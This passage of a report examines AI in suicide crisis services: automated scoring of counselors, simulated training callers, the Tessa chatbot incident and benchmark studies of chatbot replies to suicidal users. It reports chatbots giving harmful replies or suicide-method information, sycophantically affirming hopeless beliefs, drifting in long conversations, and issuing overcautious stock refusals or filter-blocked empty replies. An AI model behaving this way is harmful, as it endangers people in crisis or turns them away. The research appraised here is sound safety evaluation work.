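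The trial was originally due to enroll 50 counselors and finish in August 2026. The newer entry, *The Use of Voice-Based AI in 988 Crisis Counseling* (NCT06299384), lists 81 participants and a completion date of October 30, 2025. The 81 may include people from an earlier pilot covered by the same entry. Lyssn appears to have published no results so far.

When results appear, the most important will be callers' answers to a nine-item survey about their distress, how helpful the call was and how they got on with the counselor. The trial also measures counselors' empathy, listening and risk questions, but LyssnCrisis itself scores them. Counselors who have spent 12 weeks seeing what raises their score may learn to raise it without helping callers more. Ratings by people who do not know which group a counselor was in would be a better test.

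The caller survey also has a weakness, because counselors conduct it at the end of their own calls. The counselors know whether they are receiving feedback, and callers may be reluctant to criticize someone still on the line. Lyssn sponsors the trial, its chief executive leads it, and the company does not plan to share the data. Random assignment still makes the design much stronger than a before-and-after comparison.

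Crisis lines are already using AI to review calls, before the results are available. Lyssn's *Strengthening Frontline Support* advertises that supervisors at a Compass Health Network call center use its software to check all calls for compliance with suicide prevention protocols.

### Scoring what is easy to count

The Dutch crisis line 113 has studied a more ambitious kind of scoring, in which software sorts counselors' messages into 17 types, such as open questions, affirmations and reflections (repeating back what the caller has expressed). In *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues (2024) trained the software using 253 chats in which researchers had labeled messages by hand, which took more than four months. The software put 72 percent of messages in the right type.

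The average hides large differences between counselor behaviors. The F1 score was 0.86 for affirmations and 0.85 for closed (yes-or-no) questions, but 0.39 for giving advice without the caller's permission and 0.31 for confronting the caller. The last two are among the behaviors a supervisor would most want to know about, but the software had few examples of them to learn from. A dashboard built on this software would therefore be more reliable for praising counselors than for flagging problems.

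A score can also penalize good practice. Motivational interviewing favors open questions, so the coding scheme counts closed questions as inconsistent with the method. "Are you thinking about suicide?" is a closed question that counselors should ask. If a crisis line ranked counselors by the share of their messages consistent with motivational interviewing, they would have a small reason to avoid asking it.

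Crisis lines may focus on what software can count, whether or not it helps callers. A score based only on risk questions would have missed the benefit of the suicide intervention training that Gould's group tested, because the trained counselors were no more likely to ask those questions. Before a line uses an automated score to judge staff, it should check whether counselors with higher scores get better ratings from callers or have fewer callers leave partway through. If they don't, supervisors can still use the software to find calls worth reviewing, but they should ignore its ranking of counselors.

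### Surveillance of staff

Lyssn advertises more than 75 measures of counselor performance in *Crisis Care*. When a service goes from reviewing a 3 percent sample to reviewing all calls, all of a counselor's bad nights go on record, and counselors who feel watched may stick to the script when a caller needs something else.

There is little evidence on how crisis counselors respond to constant scoring. The closest evidence comes from the introduction of 988's performance metrics, which did not involve AI. WashU Brown School's *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* summarizes interviews with 21 counselors and seven managers in Missouri. The standard measures did not always fit a caller's needs, and counselors sometimes went over the recommended call length or adapted safety plans. Morale stayed strong where managers were open about the metrics.

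Pendergraft makes the best case for wider review. He says counselors who are burning out can stop doing the parts of the job that are hardest on them, and managers struggle to notice. A random 3 percent sample is also unfair because one bad call can dominate a counselor's record.

I find that case persuasive for coaching but not for discipline. Counselors should see their scores before their manager does and be able to challenge them against the recording. A supervisor should listen to the call before acting on a low score, and no one should lose shifts because of a score. These limits barely reduce the software's usefulness, since its purpose is to select which calls a supervisor hears.

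### Experience without feedback

Volunteers do not always improve as they take more conversations. *Adapting from Downturns* (Nguyen, Olson and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 50 and latest 50 conversations of Crisis Text Line volunteers who had handled at least 125. The service assigns conversations at random. An LLM rated, from 1 to 5, how well each conversation ended, and agreed with human judges 94 percent of the time. Volunteers improved on average, but 36 percent did not improve.

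Some of the 36 percent may be due to chance, which typically moves an average of 50 such scores by nearly 0.2 points. The ratings also measure only how a conversation ended, and Nguyen and colleagues call them a precise but narrow proxy for quality.

The researchers also built software to identify which volunteers improve. In conversations that ended badly, it finds the "downturn", the counselor reply after which the forecast chance of the texter leaving abruptly rises most. It then finds a similar moment later in the volunteer's career and summarizes what the volunteer did differently. Given both early and late conversations, it could tell the most improved volunteers from the least improved 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predicting improvement from early conversations alone is harder. These predictions are too inaccurate to use for deciding which volunteers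 should get a supervisor's time, but the downturns could give a supervisor and a new volunteer specific moments to discuss.

### Simulated callers

Trainees traditionally practice by role-playing with a colleague, which takes up two people's time. The Dutch children's helpline, De Kindertelefoon, trained more than 340 new volunteers in 2023.

The Trevor Project, a US crisis service for LGBTQ young people, was an early user of simulated callers. Hepburn reports in *Flight Simulators for Mental Health* that Google contributed $2.7 million and nearly 30 employees for six months to help build two personas, Riley and Drew. *Time* named the simulator one of the best inventions of 2021. Two of the Trevor Project's leaders founded ReflexAI in 2022 to sell similar tools. Its customers include 988 centers in Oregon and Washington State. ReflexAI's chief executive, Sam Dorison, says trainees became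 more comfortable asking about suicide directly and arrived better prepared for role-play with a human trainer.

ReflexAI's *Increased Practice Simulations and Feedback Results in Stronger 988 Counselor Performance* compares counselors at the Washington center by how many practice simulations they had completed. Among 174 counselors, the 51 who had completed at least eight earned the top overall rating in 17 percent more conversations than the 91 who had completed fewer than four. The gap was 18 percent for risk assessment and 16 percent for empathy. But the company did not assign counselors to the groups at random, and more motivated counselors may both practice more and perform better. ReflexAI's own software also rated the 41,993 conversations. The vendor's figures do not show that the simulations caused the difference, though a trial could test this.

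### Practice with and without feedback

Louie, Shah and colleagues ran the best experiment so far, reported in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025). They recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain who were interested in counseling and had less than a year's experience. Each had a 10-minute text chat with a simulated client, a 20-minute practice chat with a second one and a final 10-minute chat with a third. For a random half, an LLM commented on each reply during practice, naming strengths and weaknesses and suggesting an alternative. The others practiced without comments.

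Software then measured what share of each person's messages showed a skill. The table gives the percentage-point change from the first chat to the last. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with AI feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6* | +5.4 | 15.0* |
| Good reflections | +1.4 | +3.7* | 2.3 |
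| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6* | 4.1 |
| Inappropriate suggestions | −5.9* | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Louie and colleagues conclude that practice needs feedback to work. The last column supports this conclusion only for empathy, the one skill on which the groups differed significantly. Everyone met the three clients in the same order, and the third was less forthcoming about feelings, so changes within a group combine the effects of learning and the change of client. The decline in the group without feedback accounts for nearly two-thirds of the empathy gap.

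The simulated clients' behaviour plausibly explains the decline. The researchers had instructed the clients to resist suggestions, and both groups gave fewer bad ones. But the clients responded the same way to empathetic and unempathetic messages, so novices without feedback had no sign that empathy mattered. People learn from a simulated caller's reactions, including flawed ones. Practice alone also made people more confident in their listening skills without improving those skills.

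The study has several limits that matter for crisis lines. The whole session lasted 75 minutes, nobody checked whether the gains lasted, and the study excluded suicidal clients to protect participants. No group had a human trainer or worked without AI. The models that gave feedback and the models that scored the chats also learned partly from the same expert comments, so people who followed the feedback were moving toward the kind of reply the scoring models rated highly. This last problem is worse in the trial at Protocall.

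Most participants (76 percent) found the feedback constructive and helpful. Others said it was repetitive, contradicted earlier advice or recommended empathy whatever the situation. One participant with experience of substance-use work said it kept recommending more empathy in a case where they would have called child protection. Another, who received criticism on six of seven replies, felt that nothing would ever be right. The researchers suggest showing one example of each type of mistake, which would be easier to accept.

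AI feedback can also be too generous. In *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training*, Haber, Levi-Belz and colleagues (2026) had an LLM grade 54 practice conversations with a simulated suicidal colleague. Its scores correlated at 0.72 with the average of three human raters, but they were 1.2 points higher on a 10-point scale. A crisis line could correct for consistent generosity by raising the pass mark, but not for the remaining disagreement, since a correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation in the human scores. Trainees can use AI grades to help decide what to practice next, but crisis lines should not rely on them to decide who is ready to take calls.

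### Callers who are too cooperative

LLMs tend to be agreeable, and so are the callers they play. *PatientAct* (2026) describes a persistent pattern in which simulated clients disclose too readily, accept a counselor's new way of seeing things without resistance and resolve their main problem in one session. Experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found a simulated client too agreeable and too polished to let people practice setting boundaries or repairing a conversation that had gone wrong. A trainee who has practiced only with such callers may be unprepared for one who gives one-word answers or says they are fine when they aren't.

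Instructing the model to resist does not fully solve the problem. One of Louie's participants thought the client was stuck in a loop of polite refusals, whereas most real people would eventually agree to a suggestion just to end the conversation. In Haber's simulation, the colleague could not mention suicidal thoughts before the tenth turn or accept help before the twentieth. Rules like these lengthen the conversation but reward patience more than skill, because the caller holds out for a set number of turns whatever the trainee says.

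A better simulation makes the caller's openness depend on what the trainee says. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes one for children's helplines, in which the trainee talks to a simulated nine-year-old who is being bullied. The software matches each of the trainee's messages to one of 38 intentions, such as asking how the child feels. The intention changes the child's beliefs, including whether the trainee can be trusted, and those beliefs determine what the child says next. An LLM then phrases the reply naturally. If the trainee skips the stages of a good conversation, the child may leave. In a test with 37 people recruited online, participants found this version more believable than an older one with prewritten replies, but the study did not measure whether anyone learned more.

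*Beyond Compliance* (2026) instead trains the LLM itself to reason about why a client would hold back. Neither approach has yet been shown to help trainees do better with real callers. To test this, a crisis line could randomly assign new counselors to extra simulated practice or extra human role-play, then have supervisors who don't know the assignments review each counselor's first 20 real contacts.

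For now, crisis lines have good reason to keep the order Dorison describes at the Trevor Project, with simulated callers early in training and human role-play later. With software, a nervous trainee can practise asking about suicide 30 times without tiring a colleague. A trainer playing a caller can go silent, lie or become angry in response to something the trainee says, and see how the trainee copes. The trainer's judgement is also a better basis than any score for deciding that someone is not yet ready for a real caller.

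## When software replies to the person in crisis

Trainees' mistakes with simulated callers hurt nobody, but when software answers real callers, its mistakes reach someone in distress without a counselor editing the reply first. A few support services have let software answer anyway or have planned to. The best-known case comes from an eating-disorder charity rather than a crisis line.

### The chatbot at an eating-disorder charity

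The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, ran a helpline for more than 20 years with a few paid staff and up to 200 volunteers. In March 2023, shortly after the staff voted to unionize, NEDA told them the helpline would close at the start of June. Managers said more and more callers were in crisis, and that volunteers could not safely handle these calls, which exposed the charity to lawsuits. NEDA planned to point people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. It said Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline, but NEDA would have offered little else to someone who wanted a conversation.

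Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis had helped design Tessa for a much narrower job, a short course on body image for people at risk of an eating disorder. The software followed fixed rules to choose from replies that people had written in advance. In a randomized trial with about 700 women, those who used Tessa became slightly less preoccupied with weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The trial tested prevention, so it gave no evidence that Tessa could help someone already ill or in crisis.

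On May 29, 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted on Instagram that Tessa had given her the kind of weight-loss advice that can worsen eating disorders. NEDA took the chatbot down the next day, two days before the helpline was due to close.

Since the trial, Cass, the company that hosted Tessa, had upgraded its system and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's chief executive told NPR that the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

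The trial results therefore applied to a version that people were no longer using. A user made the fault public before the charity or the company did, which suggests that neither was reading enough of the conversations to catch it. A service that lets software reply to people should have the right to refuse updates and should repeat its safety tests before each one goes live.

### Seoul's plan and the shortage behind it

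The Biggish's *Seoul suicide hotline deploys AI triage*, a 2026 article, reports that Seoul planned to make a Korean chatbot, Maeumi, the first point of contact on its suicide prevention hotline. Maeumi would offer initial emotional support and then pass the caller to a counselor. Despite its headline, the article describes a plan and gives no start date. It cites no city document and does not explain how the software would recognize a caller who needs a person immediately, so it is weak evidence of what callers would experience.

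Borneo Bulletin's *Seoul sets ambitious target to halve suicide rate by 2030* describes an earlier strategy that would add text messaging, the messaging app KakaoTalk and a chatbot to the city's 24-hour hotline, and raise its staff from 12 to 30 by 2026. If each counselor works 40 hours a week, a staff of 12 averages fewer than three people on duty at a time, and a staff of 30 averages about seven.

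Seoul also had experience with an AI system that answers calls to 119, the fire and ambulance number, when a disaster or heavy rain causes a surge, according to the government site Smart City Korea (2025). The system connects urgent callers to staff first and spots duplicate reports from the same area. Suicide calls are harder to sort this way because the caller may say very little at first and is usually the only person who knows about the emergency. Someone reporting a fire wants to explain it at once, and neighbors' calls can confirm it.

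South Korea's national suicide line, 109, shows why officials find such plans attractive. It answered fewer than half of its daily calls in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s suicide fix starts with answering calls*. The national government responded mainly by hiring more counselors. Asia Business Daily's *Not Missing a Single Call* reports that the health ministry decided to increase their number from 103 to 200 and to give them AI software that helps with counseling reports. Edaily's *자살예방상담전화 상담 공백 메운다…새마을회 자원봉사자 긴급 투입* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government brought in nine volunteers for a month to cover the gap until new counselors could start.

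### Services that keep software out of the conversation

Some crisis lines have ruled out AI replies. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, notes that Trans Lifeline promises support from people, without machine learning, and that Crisis Text Line uses AI for triage and training while human counselors handle every conversation.

Even so, chatbot text can reach callers at a service that forbids it. Some of the Crisis Text Line volunteers Neville interviewed used ChatGPT to proofread their messages or look up how to respond to a particular problem. One pasted in parts of real conversations and asked for suggestions. Crisis Text Line gives volunteers a library of vetted resources, so these volunteers apparently found a chatbot quicker or more useful. A service that wants to keep outside AI out of its conversations may need to make its library easier to search as well as enforce the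 ban.

Neville objects that people in crisis want someone who can understand what they feel, and that AI replies can only offer a fluent imitation of empathy. In an Australian survey that Neville cites, both the general public and users of the crisis service Lifeline strongly preferred a real person. About half said they would be less inclined to contact the service if they learned it was automated.

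The disagreement is about whether a caller benefits from the words themselves or from knowing that a person chose them. A case from Koko, a peer-support platform, suggests that both matter. Neville describes how Koko used GPT-3, an early LLM, to rewrite messages to people seeking help without their informed consent. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said publicly in 2023 that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages more highly than human ones, but that the effect disappeared once they learned how Koko had produced them. Morris's account was informal and had no published analysis. If it is right, blind comparisons of replies will overstate how well AI would do on a crisis line that tells callers when it uses AI.

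### Chatbots that recognize risk but do not ask

Researchers have mostly tested general-purpose chatbots, using invented or stored messages. The newest test involves VERA-MH, a free benchmark that scores how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's automatic scores match those of clinicians.

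Researchers generated 90 conversations in which one LLM played a person with mental health problems and another replied as a chatbot. GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro each acted as the chatbot in 30 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected signs of risk, asked directly about them, guided the person to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI system.

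The chatbots were much better at detecting risk than at asking about it. Clinicians recorded a failure to recognize signs of risk in only 4 of the 270 ratings, but in 144 (53 percent) they recorded a failure to find out whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The chatbots did about as badly at this as the helpers in Mishara's silent monitoring. The comparison is rough because the clinicians expected a question only where there was some sign of risk, but it shows that a fluent chatbot can fall far short of what 988 requires of its counselors.

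Clinicians also recorded a chatbot sharing information about suicide methods in ten ratings. Three people rated each of the 90 conversations, so these ratings came from at least four conversations.

None of the three chatbots was a crisis service, and a crisis line could instruct its software to ask about suicide early in each conversation. The failure to ask may therefore be easy to fix, but the software would still have to respond well to the answer.

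### Whether an automatic judge can replace clinicians

Clinicians cannot reread hundreds of conversations each time a company updates its model, so VERA-MH uses an LLM as the judge. Bentley and colleagues compared its ratings with the clinicians' using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The researchers compared clinicians' ratings in pairs, and the two ratings differed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17 percent. Given how often clinicians used each rating, random scores would have differed about 72 percent of the time, so alpha was about 0.77.

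The judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 against the rating that most clinicians chose. A majority rating smooths out individual quirks, so this score does not make it more reliable than a clinician. The judge differed from individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 cases, almost exactly as often as the clinicians differed from one another.

Whether the judge catches dangerous replies matters more to a crisis line than average agreement. By majority rating, clinicians identified 106 instances of high potential for harm. The four LLMs tested as judges each caught between 77 and 85 percent of them, missing 16 to 24. An automatic judge can quickly show that an update has made a chatbot worse, but a good score from it is not enough to declare the chatbot safe.

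Clinicians also rated the simulated people's way of communicating as only "somewhat realistic" on average, and thought it matched the intended level of openness in 37 percent of cases. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company whose staff ran the study, so an outside team should repeat it.

### How often replies are harmful

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested more messages but only one reply at a time. They took 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets, including 380 about suicidal thoughts and 139 about self-harm, and sent each one three times to five LLMs, without instructions or earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini, one of the five models tested, then scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness had helped to write.

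The table shows how often replies received the lowest possible score and how often replies to suicidal messages scored in the middle of the scale.

| Model | Harmful, suicidal messages | Harmful, self-harm messages | Middling, suicidal messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.35% | 1.20% | 0.35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% | 0.53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14% | 2.88% | 26.93% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.19% | 4.80% | 5.88% |
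| Grok 4 Fast | 6.40% | 17.51% | 2.28% |

On self-harm messages, Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies about 15 times as often as GPT-5 nano, although the two models were released within weeks of each other. A crisis line that chose a model for its general ability or price could easily pick a dangerous one.

Newer models from the same company can also be much better. The share of middling replies fell from 27 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, to almost none with its GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025. The fall in harmful replies to suicidal messages is less certain because the lower figure comes from about four replies out of 1,140.

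The scores come from GPT-4o mini, which was within one point of two human experts' scores 84 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent between the experts. There was no sign that it favored its own replies, since it gave them the lowest average score of the five models.

A harmful-reply rate of 0.35 percent can't be compared directly with the 0.3 percent of calls in which Mishara's team heard a helper tell a caller to go ahead with suicide, because the first is a share of replies and the second is a share of calls. A counselor at the Dutch crisis line 113 writes about 25 messages in a typical chat. If each of 25 AI replies had an independent 0.35 percent chance of being harmful, about 8 percent of conversations would contain at least one harmful reply. The real share would probably be lower, because many messages in a conversation are less difficult than those in the test. A crisis line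 still needs to measure harm per conversation.

### Replies that invite less conversation

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested how an LLM responds as a person reveals more risk factors for suicide. Forty US therapists and three trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a fully open LLM from the Allen Institute for AI, in July 2025. Each client made seven statements, each revealing a new risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The participants put the statements in their own words and marked which of five features that clinicians would expect appeared in each of the 829 replies.

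Nearly all the replies expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but only 14 percent invited the person to keep talking. Invitations also became rarer as the conversation continued. When the statement concerned past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5 percent on the first turn to 0.8 percent on the seventh. Over the same turns, the replies became more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly.

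Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal from people who disclose risk, and warn that it could feel like rejection. However, every turn added a risk factor, so their design cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of conversation length. The replies might have become just as closed after seven messages about a difficult week at work. A control group of clients who disclosed nothing new would have settled this. The study also covers only one fairly small model, and its clients followed a script regardless of how the model replied.

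The nine models in these three tests date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made six of them, have since released newer models, so the error rates probably overstate how often the best current models fail. Crisis lines should still test for the kinds of failure the studies found.

### Four faults to test for

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models they tested struggled with people who hinted at danger or asked for information without giving a reason. In one test, someone said they had drafted a farewell letter and asked what else to do before they were gone. GPT-4o mini replied with a checklist for changing employers. Yet when the researchers asked the same model to classify the message, it chose suicidal ideation.

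The model could evidently recognize the danger when that was its only task, but when it replied, it followed the most ordinary reading of the request. A crisis line could therefore have separate software classify each message before the LLM writes a reply. If the classifier flagged a message, the reply would have to ask a direct question. After a false alarm, the caller would get only one unnecessary question, so the line could set the threshold much lower than it would for moving someone up the queue.

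GPT-4o mini's many middling scores came largely from a stock reply that apologized, said it could not help and suggested a professional. Such replies avoid dangerous advice but can leave the person feeling turned away, a flaw that a test counting only harmful replies would miss. DeepSeek's replies were safe but long and impersonal. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout used a more dangerous formula, giving a brief warning and then the information they should have withheld.

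**Drift in long conversations.** An LLM writes each reply from the whole conversation so far. As the conversation grows, the LLM's original instructions make up less of that text, and patterns in the conversation tend to continue. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The three tests provide little evidence about this because they covered a single message, seven turns and at most 20 turns, while people in crisis may write for hours or return to the same conversation every night.

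Chatbots can agree too readily because companies train them partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. In ordinary use the result is flattery. In a crisis, someone may insist that their family would be better off without them, and the reply has to take the pain seriously without accepting the conclusion. Bentley and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots affirmed harmful beliefs, but in their own study only one of 270 ratings recorded overly validating statements. Newer models may be better at this. The simulated people may also have been too cooperative to expose the fault, as simulated callers often are. A better test would have a person keep arguing for the same hopeless belief for an hour.

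### The case for letting software answer

The simplest argument for direct AI replies is that software is always available. About half a million calls to 988 went unanswered in fiscal 2025, and 109 answered fewer than half of its calls for months. Software can hold many conversations at once without becoming exhausted. Human counselors also make bad mistakes, and a company that finds a fault in its software can correct it in every later conversation. But an update can also introduce a fault everywhere at once, as in the Tessa case.

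People may also tell software things they would not tell a person. According to Judd and colleagues, people who use LLMs for mental health support often say it feels private and free of stigma. Someone who believes they are a burden may find it easier to message a chatbot at 3 a.m. than to call a volunteer. This advantage depends partly on what the software does with the information, because callers who fear that a counselor will send the police would have the same reason to fear a chatbot that could do so.

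Many people in crisis already turn to software. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. The 988 line receives about 142,000 contacts a week on all subjects. The ChatGPT figure is worldwide and the 988 figure is American, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that people who do not talk to a crisis line's chatbot may not talk to a counselor either. Some would use a general-purpose chatbot that has no counselors available. A crisis line could give its software better instructions, monitor the conversations and have staff ready to take over, though how reliably software transfers people to staff is a separate problem.

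These are good reasons to expect some benefit, but the tests above measured the quality of replies and did not track what happened to anyone afterward. Someone who feels heard by a chatbot may be in just as much danger the next day. Crisis counselors' results are also uncertain, but most of the suicidal callers whom Gould and colleagues interviewed said the call had kept them from killing themselves, and a high score for empathetic text is not comparable evidence.

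### Who would gain and who would hang up

An AI reply can be better than an unanswered call and still be a bad first point of contact for everyone. Suppose a crisis line answers a share *a* of its callers. If it puts software first, the software can help the 1 − *a* who would otherwise have reached nobody. Suppose that it helps each of them *e* times as much as a counselor would have. But some people who would have reached a counselor may hang up rather than talk to a machine. If *d* is the share of them who do, the line helps more than it loses only if

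d < e × (1 − a) / a

| Calls the line already answers | Largest acceptable *d*, if software helps as much as a counselor | Largest acceptable *d*, if it helps half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 6% |
| 70% | 43% | 21% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that people who hang up get no other help and that everyone who stays reaches a counselor as easily as before. The second assumption is optimistic, since an AI that answers first can lengthen the queue.

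Putting software first would be a poor bet for a line such as 988, which answers about 90 percent of calls. Half of the Australian respondents said that automation would make them less likely to use a service. If one in nine answered callers stopped using the line for that reason, the loss would cancel the gain from answering the remaining calls, even with software as good as a counselor. Putting software first looks much better for a line that answers half its calls, which may explain why the idea gained support in South Korea. But if that line hired enough counselors to answer 90 percent, it would lose most of its reason to put software first.

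A crisis line can avoid most of these losses by offering software only to people who would otherwise wait or go unanswered, and by letting them keep their place in the queue. They could still be worse off if a soothing but ineffective conversation led them to stop waiting. Evaluations should therefore compare people who were offered the software with people who were not, including those who leave the queue.

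A crisis line could run this as a randomized trial on its chat service. Half the people facing a long wait would get the offer and half would wait as usual. A trained person would watch the AI conversations and could step in. If 15 percent of people normally left before a counselor joined, the trial would need about 2,030 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 12 percent. Even if only one in ten of 988's chat users waited long enough to qualify, 988 could enroll enough people in about two weeks.

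An engaging chatbot can hold someone's attention without making them safer, so fewer departures would not prove that the software had helped. Counselors should also rate each person's distress when they take over, and the researchers should contact people in both groups afterward, as Gould's team did. Reviewers would need to read every AI conversation in full. If they read 2,030 and found no harmful reply, the true share of conversations containing one would probably be below 0.15 percent.

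## Passing a person from an AI to a human

Software that replies to people in crisis needs a reliable way to bring in a human. This applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as crisis lines, because some people tell only a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, parents or best friend.

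A handover succeeds only if the software detects the danger and offers a human, the person accepts, and someone answers. Suppose software detects 90 percent of people in danger and offers all of them a counselor, 35 percent accept, and 90 percent of those get through. Only 28 percent of the people in danger would reach a counselor. Perfect detection would raise this to just under 32 percent, while increasing acceptance to 50 percent would raise it to about 40 percent. The 35 percent acceptance rate is close to what a Dutch trial found, and the 90 percent who get through is roughly the share of calls that 988 answers.

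### Noticing the danger

Software most often fails at this step by missing a hint that someone is at risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six major models in 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged gradually.

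False alarms matter too, especially for a chatbot that most people use for other things. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI figures that 1.2 million people a week, or 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users, show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would flag 1.1 million of them each week, but it would also flag 8 million other people, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

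Whether an AI's false alarms are acceptable depends on what they trigger. An unnecessary link to a crisis line wastes a few seconds of someone's time, but an unnecessary message to a relative can do lasting damage. UMass Chan Medical School's *Use of AI* advises against sending police or an ambulance based on an AI's judgment.

### Making the offer

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October, reports on new research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. The research appears to be a benchmark released the same month by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests AI models.

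For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most with one or three user messages. Each conversation had its own checklist of what a good reply should do, which an LLM drafted and a clinician rewrote. The researchers ran 25 models on every conversation three times, and a panel of three LLMs checked each final reply against the checklist. The panel agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

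The models met every checklist item for recognizing the crisis in 36,337 conversations, about 68 percent of those where the researchers could measure this. In 12,824 of those 36,337 (35.3 percent), the final reply missed at least one item about resources, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. The share with a missed item ranged from 15.9 percent for the strongest model to 69.6 percent for the weakest.

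The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missing item and found that 94.5 percent still offered some route to human help and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. If that sample is typical, only about 2 percent of the conversations in which a model recognized the crisis contained no route to a human. The usual failure was a generic or incomplete referral, so TIME's summary makes the problem sound larger than it is.

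Leaving out some of the referrals may even have been reasonable. In 21 percent of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a referral earlier and left it out of the final reply. Rein and colleagues score only the final reply, which favors a chatbot that repeats its referral every time, and some users find that repetition alienating.

Two other findings are more worrying. Scores were no better when the person was already acting on suicidal thoughts than when they were planning or recovering, although a reply should offer different help when the need is urgent. One model also returned an empty reply in 7.5 percent of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2 percent of conversations in which distress was escalating, but only 0.8 percent of those about planning suicide.

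A service can prevent most failures to offer a human counselor without a better LLM. If a classifier flags a message, ordinary software can display a button for reaching a counselor, whatever the LLM writes, even if it writes nothing. The button should stay on the screen so that the replies don't have to repeat the offer.

### What the companies' chatbots do

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, held a workshop on the subject in March 2026. The nonprofit's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* sorts companies' responses into six common types, from crisis line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding (exercises that bring a person's attention back to their surroundings). The workshop's background paper, *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), compares what each company had published by February 2026.

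| Chatbot or model | Published response to signs of suicide risk |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | A classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources |
| Gemini (Google) | Redirects to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Expresses empathy, suggests grounding exercises and points to crisis lines |
| Llama (Meta) | Supplies a classifier that outside developers can use to block replies or show banners |
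| Grok (xAI) | Shares crisis resources, reportedly not consistently |
| DeepSeek | No published policy |

The table shows what companies have published, which may differ from how their chatbots behave. According to these published accounts, if two people type the same sentence into Gemini and ChatGPT, one conversation ends and the other continues.

Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed users at risk of suicide directly to a human supporter. OpenAI had considered something close to this in *Helping people when they need it most*, which raised the idea of a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT.

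### Whether people follow a referral

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) is the best available test of how to persuade a hesitant person to contact a crisis line, though it used a website rather than a chatbot. Each month about 3,800 people take an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the site of the Dutch crisis line 113. About 70 percent score high, but fewer than 10 percent go on to the page about contacting the line. The study tested whether a short message could raise that share.

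Researchers randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little motivation to contact a crisis line to one of two groups. One group chose their main reason for not getting in touch and read a short message that addressed it. The other group read general advice. Everyone then saw a direct link to the crisis line. The most common reason for not getting in touch, in both groups, was that people did not think their problems were serious enough.

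| | Message addressing the person's reason | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 610 | 612 |
| Finished the trial | 369 | 403 |
| Used the link | 122 (33.1%) | 144 (35.7%) |

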